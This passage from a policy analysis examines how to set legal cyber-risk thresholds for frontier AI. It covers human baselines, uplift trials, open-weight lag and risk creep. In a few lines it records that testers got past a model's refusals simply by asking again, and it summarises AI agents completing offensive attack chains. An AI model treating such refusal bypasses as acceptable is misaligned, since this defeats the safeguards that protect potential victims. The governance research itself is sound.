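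The finding that an AI agent beat nine out of ten professionals holds up reasonably well under different scoring. The stronger version of the agent, ARTEMIS, still comes second on severity alone and third on technical difficulty alone. But this ranking compares it with individuals, while Meta's scenario refers to teams. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws, more than five times as many as ARTEMIS. A model can therefore outperform almost every member of a team while finding far less than the team as a whole.

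The cost comparison is less robust, which matters for a criterion like Magic's. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the stronger version $59, while Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional costs $60. The following table applies these rates to ten hours of work. It counts a flaw once for each person who found it, which gives the professionals 69 valid findings.

| | Valid findings | Cost | Cost per valid finding |
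|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Ten professionals at $60 an hour | 69 | $6,000 | $87 |
| Ten professionals at the study's fee | 69 | $20,000 | $290 |

The AI's cost advantage ranges from 1.3 times to nearly ten times, depending on the version and on what a professional costs. Magic's criterion concerns an expert working *with* a model, and most of these flaws were not comparable to zero-days in critical infrastructure, so we can't tell from the study whether any model met it. But a regulator applying a tenfold rule would also have to choose which wage to use, and that choice could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

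The agents also had different strengths from the people. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it struggled with graphical interfaces. The humans gave up on an old server that modern browsers wouldn't load, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. An agent and a person with equal scores may therefore still differ in their ability to carry out a particular attack.

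The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which favoured the attackers. The short time probably held the humans back, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would very likely do better.

Hacking contests offer much larger human samples. Black Hat MEA's *Attackers don't need AGI*, citing an international report on AI safety, describes an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software at a leading competition and finished in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. However, an open contest can attract students and hobbyists as well as professionals, and the roughly 20 teams in the top 5% may be the only ones that resemble the "expert teams" of a threshold.

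Contest records can also set the human baseline too high. Lin and colleagues note that some collections of capture-the-flag puzzles use the fastest team's time, called the first solve time, as the baseline. With hundreds of teams competing, the fastest may have been lucky or have seen a similar puzzle before. A model that takes twice as long as that team could still be faster than nearly all the others.

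Lin and colleagues object more broadly that live contests miss the most important added risk, which is how fast and cheaply many capable agents can work at once. This objection also applies to human-parity thresholds. A model slightly worse than a professional could be more dangerous than one professional if an attacker can run a thousand copies, so a red line at human level may come too late.

### How firm the human figure is

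Even AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its narrow tasks. It uses estimates for the rest, and warns that these may be too high or too low. If every estimate were 30% too low, the doubling time would stay the same, since each horizon would be wrong by the same proportion. But the horizon would be 30% too low, and a legal threshold depends on the horizon. The error is also unlikely to be uniform, because the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models, have very few human timings.

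Estimates for whole cyber ranges are even weaker. An unsigned wiki page, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, says that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Other accounts say about 20 hours. AISI's May 2026 post describes the range and reports that models completed it, but gives neither figure. Neither number is a sound basis for a rule without a published AISI estimate that explains who the expert is and how the institute arrived at the time.

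Under a rule covering any model that can do 16 hours (two working days) of expert work, a success on this range would count if the true figure is 20 hours but not if it is 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals about two and a half months of progress.

Some testers use grades instead of hours. *Offense at Scale*, by the model evaluation company Irregular, describes an "expert-tier" task in which the model must find a flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Irregular says that tasks like this had until recently separated leading models from experts. Grades avoid false precision about hours, but someone still has to decide who counts as an expert, and the number of valid findings per professional in Lin and colleagues' study ranged from 3 to 13.

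### Whether the team may use AI

The tester must decide whether the humans may use AI, because that changes what each of these comparisons means. Second place against ten unaided professionals is a different result from second place against ten who each had a good AI assistant.

If the human team is allowed to use AI, a flaw that would once have taken a month to find might take three days. It would then no longer meet Meta's one-month condition, even though it is just as dangerous to the people running the software. In the extreme case, the team hands the task to the best available model, and the test compares one model with another.

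If the human team is not allowed to use AI, the threshold stays roughly fixed, but it is based on a way of working that is disappearing. Professionals who use AI every day may become slower without it, and new ones may never learn to work unaided. An "unaided expert" in 2030 could therefore be a worse hacker than one in 2024, which would unintentionally lower the threshold.

For a legal threshold, the unaided team is the better choice, provided the rule gives its date. However, the tests become outdated. AISI already needs longer tasks, and each new task needs human timings, which will be harder to get every year. Suppose a government wanted 20 tasks of the length Meta describes, each timed with five teams of four. At $60 an hour, one team's month would cost $38,400, and the total would be $3.84 million. That is a modest sum for a government, but the exercise would require 400 person-months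 of skilled work, all done without AI tools.

It would make sense to collect those timings soon, on tasks well beyond what current models can do, and to keep the tasks secret until testers need them. The software in the tasks would become outdated, but the timings would still show what unaided experts could do, and nobody will be able to collect them later.

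## Thresholds set against existing tools

Drafters can also use attackers' existing tools as the baseline. Almost all the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members in January 2026 rely at least partly on uplift. To measure uplift, a tester has to record the attacker's success with the baseline alone and with the model added, then choose how to compare the results.

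### Differences and ratios

Subtracting one success rate from the other gives uplift in percentage points, and dividing gives it as a multiple. The two measures can rank two models in opposite orders. In the invented example below, one model helps novices with an attack and another helps skilled attackers with the same attack.

| | Baseline alone | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
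|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used by novices | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 | 40 |
| Model used by skilled attackers | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 1.75 | 300 |

A red line at a fivefold rise would stop only the novices' model, while one at 20 points would stop only the other model.

The difference is closer to harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra break-ins. But the number of attempts can matter more than either measure of uplift. If 50,000 novices and 500 skilled attackers each try once, the novices' model leads to 2,000 extra break-ins and the other model to 150. (The skilled attackers would probably do more damage per break-in.)

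*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio as the main measure. The ratio is easy to grasp, and because it has no units, researchers can compare a study that counts minutes with one that counts points. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has turned harmless people into a viable threat, and recommends the highest level of scrutiny.

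A small study could easily cross a ratio threshold by chance. If none of 20 unaided people succeed, their true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If two of 20 people using the model then succeed, the ratio is infinite, even though the difference might be due to chance. A legal threshold that uses the ratio needs a rule for studies in which no unaided participant succeeds.

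Google DeepMind's threshold covers a model that gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends not only on the success rate but also on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try twice a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 5% raises the harm to $100 million, and if another 1,000 people start trying because of the model, the harm reaches $200 million. A regulator should care most about expected harm, but an experiment on volunteers who have agreed to attack something can't show how many new attackers a model would create.

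### What developers count as existing

The developers' policies differ mainly in what they include in the baseline. The table combines the Frontier Model Forum's surveys from 2025 and January 2026 with Meta's later revision.

| Policy | Baseline | Does other AI count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Other publicly available research or tools" | Presumably, if it is public |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now | Yes, including open-weight models |
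| Meta, 2025 ("net new" test) | Existing tools and resources | Yes, including other frontier models |
| Meta, April 2026 ("net new" test) | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | No |
| Google DeepMind | Unstated in the threshold | Unstated |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Unstated | Unstated |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction (2025) | "2023-level online resources" | Unclear |

Under Meta's 2025 test, an outcome could stop counting as new because of a rival's model. The 2026 test no longer allows this, which reverses the answer to the most important question in the table.

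Anthropic's 2023 baseline belongs to a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey presents it as general. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* gives the wording as of May 2025. Testers were to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic's cyber clause, as of January 2026, covered a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, and it had no baseline year.

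A baseline date alone also doesn't settle whether the comparison group can use AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already online resources in 2023, so a tester could reasonably allow both or neither. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology avoids the problem because it predates them.

Under a separate rule, Google may adjust a model's security level if the model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This condition prevents a company from citing a model known to have caused harm to excuse its own. But harm takes time to demonstrate, so a dangerous model released last week can still be used as a comparison.

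### What depends on counting AI

Suppose that half of all novices can break into a typical unpatched office network with a new model. The uplift depends almost entirely on what the comparison group may use. (These figures are also invented.)

| Baseline | Success with baseline alone | Success with new model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and non-AI hacking tools | 5% | 50% | 45 points | 10 |
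| The same, plus open-weight models | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| The same, plus rivals' hosted models | 49% | 50% | 1 point | 1.02 |

The model looks alarming against the strictest baseline and almost irrelevant against the most generous one. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that smaller open-source models, especially in groups, are already as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that were true of hacking, there would be little uplift left to find, and a threshold like Microsoft's would rarely stop anything. A regulator shouldn't accept this strong claim without a test, but the threshold weakens as the gap between these models narrows, even if the gap never closes.

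Counting open-weight models as existing tools is easier to justify than counting hosted ones, because attackers may lose access to a hosted model. If a regulator clears a new model by comparing it with a hosted one, and the hosted model's owner then restricts it, the new model becomes the attackers' best option. A comparison with a rival's hosted model should also leave that model's safeguards on, because attackers have to deal with them.

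The argument for using existing tools as a baseline is that it measures what a release changes. If anyone can already download an equally good hacking model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and keeps it from defenders. A relative threshold can also catch a model that greatly helps novices break into poorly defended networks, which OpenAI's Critical bar might miss. However, because the baseline rises as tools improve, it can permit risk creep, in which each release adds little risk but the total keeps growing.

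### How a trial measures uplift

Most of these policies use what people can do without the model as the baseline, and the most direct way to measure that is a randomised controlled trial. AISI commissioned one from RAND, an American research institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 participants less skilled than expert attackers and grouped them into skill tiers, from novices to people with technical backgrounds.

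Half the participants, chosen at random, used AI, and the other half worked without it as a control group. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly between the groups on average, so a gap in their results reflects the effect of AI.

The participants then had up to eight hours to attempt challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These included three complete attack chains of different difficulty. The main outcome was whether participants completed a chain. The researchers also measured progress through the individual questions and time taken. The AI group used models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

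The control group serves as the baseline, and it is difficult to set up. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving it web search and other ordinary tools, because withholding them would make the model look more useful than it is. But many search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with normal web access is still exposed to AI. A 2023 baseline would be even harder to set up, because researchers would have to reconstruct the internet of that year.

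For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in various fields. The interviewees described related problems. Developers update models and safety filters partway through a study, so participants may not all receive the same treatment. Some people in the control group may use AI anyway. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and their skill changes as the technology spreads. Researchers can address some of these problems by using a frozen version of the model, but that version resembles the product less and less as developers update it.

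Trials may also be too small. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold rise as an example. By a standard calculation, that takes about 470 people in each group if the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, but only about 70 if it rises from 40% to 70%. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total, so a typical trial could easily miss a fivefold rise in a low success rate. A finding of "no significant uplift" from such a trial is weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues would require developers who claim safety to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

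### What the cyber trials found

Few cyber trials exist, and the early ones are now mainly of historical interest. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people of varying skill played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. The Frontier Model Forum labels only two entries as uplift studies in its list of public cyber evaluations, which it doesn't claim is complete. Both are 2024 Meta papers, one on Llama 3 and the other on a set of tests called CyberSecEval 3.

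In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI provided little uplift on complete attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5, but the estimates for completing chains were generally not statistically significant. The clearest gains for novices were on the first questions of each chain. The researchers think AI gave people basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than a boost at every step. If real novices respond the same way, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases their success rate.

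Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these results weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps slower people finish, their times count toward the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group fail and are left out. This would make AI look less helpful than it was.

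The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the AI group met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Testing with safeguards in place is right for an acceptability threshold, because real customers would face the same refusals, but for a trigger threshold it probably understates what the models could do for an attacker who got past them.

A smaller study found clearer uplift. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named for attackers who rely on other people's code, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave novices eight attack scenarios. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero, but it runs from an almost negligible effect to nearly two steps. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task,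 also found uplift, but it was not statistically significant. Partial progress is easier to detect than complete attacks, and an extra step doesn't help an attacker who fails at a later one.

Neither trial used a 2026 model, and the published cyber trials appear to stop at 2025 models. They show that some uplift for novices was likely by then, but they can't support a claim that current models give little uplift.

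A biology trial had a similar problem with difficult tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. With 153 participants in two roughly equal groups, that is about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from a moderately helpful one.

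### Whose uplift, and how much is significant

The novices in the RAND trial seem to have gained more than the technical participants. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who worked both with and without AI-written code. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided results, part of this could be regression to the mean, because someone who did badly through bad luck tends to improve on the next attempt anyway.

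IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a different pattern from a hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only ones. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, puts the AI teams' advantage at 3.89 times on medium-difficulty challenges and 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. These ratios don't strictly measure uplift, because teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those that used it may have been better organised to begin with.

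Uplift depends on the task as well as the person. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of reverse engineering from the French research centre EURECOM, found that AI brought novices up to expert level at understanding code. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, where false alarms worsened people's performance. A model could therefore show large uplift at one stage of an attack and negative uplift at another.

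A threshold must therefore specify the attacker. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's High level refers to an attacker with low to medium skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies generally neglect highly skilled, well-funded groups, even though these could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it includes models that enable expert attackers to carry out new strategies against hardened targets.

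The policies are even less clear about how much uplift is too much. They use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Frontier Model Forum says developers must decide for themselves what these mean. How large a gain seems also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. An 18-point gain is a 5.5-fold rise if the baseline is 4%, but less than a 1.4-fold rise if it is 50%. "Significant" also has a statistical meaning that a company could exploit. In a very large trial, an uplift too small to matter can be statistically significant, while in a small trial a dangerous uplift may not be. A legal text should avoid the word and state a number and the confidence required.

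### When the AI works alone

Four weeks after RAND published its trial, some of the same researchers published a follow-up that makes the original look out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running its models as agents, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human mainly dealt with stalled processes.

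The follow-up wasn't a trial, and one of the runs wasn't fully independent because a model used progress that a different model had left on the target. But the difference is too large for these limitations to explain. On the harder chains, the success rate rose from almost zero for people with 2025 chatbots to 100% for agents from April 2026. The trial may have measured the chatbots correctly but still been a poor guide to policy by the time it came out.

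Part of the trouble is that trials are slow. The trial began in September 2025 and RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, almost nine months later. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizons would have nearly doubled twice in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running full trials only occasionally and predicting the uplift of newer models from their benchmark scores. This would be much quicker, but a formula fitted to data from people using chatbots would probably have failed to predict the uplift when the same people could hand the whole task to an agent.

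The design also stops making sense when the human contributes nothing. A trial of Claude Code on these challenges would mostly measure whether participants could install it, and volunteers might do worse than the agent alone if they interrupted it. Serious attackers are unlikely to behave like such volunteers. According to Anthropic, the higher-risk ones build systems in which models link the stages of an attack with minimal human input. UK AISI found that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, with no technical sophistication required from the operator.

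Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a design that includes a third condition, in which the AI attempts the task alone. Testers would then see the problem, because the assisted group would do no better than the AI by itself. In that case, they could skip the assisted group for later models and compare each new agent with the stored results of the unaided control group. This would take days instead of months, and the baseline would be fixed at the year of the trial. If open-weight AI counts as an existing tool under the threshold, testers can run the best open-weight agent and the new one on the same targets, without human participants.

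## What happens to each threshold as capability spreads

If open-weight models count as existing tools, the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a better one, so a new model has to be more capable to show the same uplift. A simple growth model shows how fast a relative-uplift threshold rises and whether the best models ever cross it.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose the capability of the best models doubles every D months, and the tools that anyone can get reach the same level L months later. After t months the best models have improved by a factor of 2^(t/D). The public tools have only reached the level the best models had L months earlier, so they stand at 2^((t − L)/D) on the same scale. Dividing the best models' level by the public tools' level gives the uplift:

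uplift = 2^(L/D)

The date, t, cancels out, so under these assumptions uplift depends only on the lag and the doubling time and stays constant however capable the models become.

AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind hosted ones. These rough figures imply an uplift of about 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month one, while capability grows about 34-fold in two years. The table uses the seven-month lag and sets the public tools' capability at 1 on the starting date.

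| Month | Public tools | Best new model | Uplift | Tenfold bar, moving baseline | Tenfold bar, baseline fixed at month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 24 | 10 |
| 12 | 5.9 | 16 | 2.8 | 59 | 10 |
| 18 | 14 | 40 | 2.8 | 142 | 10 |
| 24 | 34 | 97 | 2.8 | 344 | 10 |

So an uplift threshold keeps rising in absolute terms, exactly as fast as public tools improve. The best new model in month 24 is 97 times as capable as the public tools of month 0, but it is no closer to the threshold than the best new model was in month 0.

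A model crosses a tenfold bar only if its lead over the public tools is longer than D × log2(10), or about 15.6 months. The required lead is 10.9 months for a fivefold bar and 4.7 months, one doubling time, for a twofold bar. The twofold figure falls inside AISI's range. A regulator using a twofold bar would therefore restrict a model with a seven-month lead and clear one with a four-month lead, but measurements of lag aren't precise enough to tell those cases apart reliably.

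With a fixed-year baseline, by contrast, every leading model eventually exceeds the tenfold threshold. If the baseline is the best model that existed on the freeze date, this happens after 15.6 months. If the baseline is the public tools available on that date, the best models cross the threshold sooner, after roughly 9 to 12 months, because they started out ahead. By month 15.6, public tools that anyone can download for free exceed it too.

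### How far behind the public tools are

AISI based its estimate on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models did worse on longer attacks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models in cyber, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range is probably longer than AISI's headline figure. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that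 stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task.

The lag used to be longer. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. At the 4.7-month doubling time, that is an uplift of 2.4 to 4.4 times. A threefold threshold might therefore have covered some hosted models in 2025 that it would not cover in 2026, purely because open models were no longer as far behind.

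Other groups have mostly measured general ability instead of hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages many benchmarks into one index. Its *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, up from three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to a summary by Signal and Syntax.

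For hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. It summarizes a study with the same figures as Lyptus Research's. The study's doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, so by these figures the lag equals one doubling and the uplift is a factor of two.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months | Uplift at a 4.7-month doubling time |
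|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | Cyber | 6 to 10 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| AISI, 2026 models | Cyber | 4 to 7 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GLM-5 | Cyber | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 | 1.8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | 2.4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 | 3.3 |

The last column is only a rough guide for the estimates of general ability, which may grow at a different rate from hacking ability. But none of the lags is close to 15.6 months, so by these figures a tenfold threshold over open-weight models would have restricted nothing.

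### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Lag is a backward-looking measure. It gives the time since a hosted model first matched today's open model, which can differ from the lead of today's best hosted model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a general index, where GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best hosted model by then scored nine points higher. Lag and lead agree when capability grows steadily, but they can differ widely after a sudden jump.

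AISI ran its tests just after such a jump in cyber capability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will do the same. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The uplift on complete attacks in mid-2026 was therefore probably much larger than 2.8. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still writing about sudden change, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

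A sudden jump in capability can push a model over a relative-uplift threshold only temporarily. Suppose the best hosted model becomes four times as capable overnight, while public tools are seven months behind. Its uplift rises from 2.8 to 11.2, which crosses a tenfold threshold. Once open models make the same jump, the uplift falls back to 2.8 and the threshold no longer restricts the hosted model, although neither its abilities nor hospitals' defenses have changed. With a four-month lag, the uplift would peak at 7.2 and the regulator would never intervene.

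The other weak assumption is that a time horizon can stand in for harm. Harm can grow much faster than skill. In the earlier example of a five-stage intrusion, raising the success rate at each stage from 50% to 90% is a 1.8-fold improvement, but it makes completed intrusions 19 times as common. An uplift of 1.8 could therefore, in an unlucky case, turn attacks that nearly always fail into attacks that usually work. Harm can also grow more slowly than skill if defenders use the same models to repair their systems.

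An attacker who spends more on an open model may also make up much of its lag behind hosted models, at least on tasks where extra attempts help. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when testers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. That 3.4-fold increase came from spending alone and is larger than the estimated gap between open and hosted models.

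### Risk creep

The moving bar in the table doesn't restrict any model because public tools keep pace with the best models. It can also fail because developers release their improvements in small steps. Suppose a rule restricts any model that is twice as capable as the best one available, and several companies then release ten models between them, each 1.4 times as capable as the last. Every model complies, but together they multiply capability by about 29 (1.4 to the tenth power). At AISI's growth rate, this would take less than two years, with a release roughly every ten weeks.

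Every assessment in this example was correct, and nobody cheated. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same problem with "net new" thresholds, where small increases from several models compound. If attacks cost $20 million a year at the start, as in the earlier example of expected harm, and harm rose in proportion to capability, the annual cost would reach about $580 million by the tenth release.

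A developer could also raise the baseline on purpose. A company with a model 2.7 times as capable as anything available could publish two weaker versions before the full model, with each release 1.4 times as capable as the one before. A drafter can block this by leaving a company's own recent releases out of its baseline, but that doesn't stop ten companies from raising the baseline in turn.

A regulator could instead measure the total uplift by comparing every new model with the tools that existed before the first of the ten releases. That would work, but it is the same as using a fixed-year baseline.

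### One careless release

The baseline can creep up gradually, but a single company can also raise it for everyone at once. Suppose public tools can do hacking tasks that take an expert one hour. Company A hosts a model with a 2.8-hour time horizon, so it must monitor its users under a twofold uplift threshold. Company B then publishes the weights of a model with a 2.5-hour horizon and no serious safeguards. Company A's uplift over public tools drops from 2.8 to 1.12, and the threshold no longer requires it to monitor. The next developer would now cross the threshold only with a five-hour model, whereas a two-hour model would have been enough the day before.

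B can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them. The rule makes this worse by also releasing A from its duties, even though A could still have kept its slightly better model under control.

GLM-5.2 suggests that the real market is close to this situation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. These tests are narrower than AISI's and may overstate the model's ability, since AISI found it months behind. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai had trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, even a hosted release can raise the public baseline, because rivals can train on the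 model's outputs.

A drafter can limit the damage by excluding from the baseline any model that someone stole or published in breach of the rule. Otherwise, every other developer could use one developer's breach as an excuse. But the baseline will then differ from what attackers really have, and the exclusion won't cover a release that was lawful in the country where it happened.

### Whether it helps to restrict what attackers already have

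People who favour a moving baseline can reply that restricting a model protects almost nobody if attackers can already download an equally good one. The risk may have grown 29-fold, but banning the tenth model would leave the first nine available.

This is right for a perfect substitute, but two models with similar test scores can still differ in cost, reliability and ease of use, and all three affect how many attacks happen.

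The evidence on cost favours the reply. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker who could use an open model for such tasks would not save money by switching to a hosted model of the kind AISI tested.

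But AISI chose those tasks because both models were reliable on them. When reliability differs, the model that is cheaper per run can cost more per success. Suppose the $85 model completes an attack in 60% of runs and the $46 model in 10% (both rates are invented). Each success then costs $142 with the first model and $460 with the second. The second model also fails nine times for each success, on average, which gives defenders nine chances to notice. A regulator who compared only the price per run, or only the hardest task each model had ever solved, would wrongly treat the two as substitutes.

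Ease of use depends on safeguards as well as skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. For many attackers, a weaker model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger one whose provider bans them. But someone has to run the open model, and a novice may find it easier to open an account with a hosted service.

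Recent attacks in Britain show that making existing methods cheaper and faster can matter a great deal. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The NCSC's post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack and that developers had built for authorised security tests. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

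The NCSC says the agents' tools offer no new capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. It also says the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Both statements can be true. The frameworks would not cross a threshold based on whether attackers can do something new, but they might cross one based on speed or cost per successful attack.

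Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the frameworks look for default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar weaknesses, so the targets were mostly easy. A threshold that required hardened targets would miss this activity. The magazine also reports that the security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

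The NCSC's account doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed. Martin's article doesn't quantify the rise or separate attackers who used open models from those who bought access to hosted ones. The attacks are also noisy, so organisations may be noticing a larger share of them than they did of attacks by humans. Still, the reports are evidence that an ability can keep causing new harm after it first becomes available, because people went on finding cheaper ways to use it.

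Delay also has some value. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws. If a developer withholds the weights of a new leading model, attackers may have an equivalent within seven months, but a hospital can install many patches in that time. The reply is therefore much stronger against restricting a model that only matches public tools than against restricting one that is ahead of them.

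### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers face the same problem with their own safeguards, which cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skips such monitoring can undercut a careful company on price, and the public still faces the risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written clauses that let them adjust their safeguards if this happens.

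OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

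Google's version, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in June 2025, needs no particular release to trigger it. Google's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Google describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would have much less social value if only a few companies followed them.

Anthropic's clause at that time had the earliest trigger. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, even if the competitor hadn't released anything. In return, it promised to stay more conservative than that competitor and to argue for regulation.

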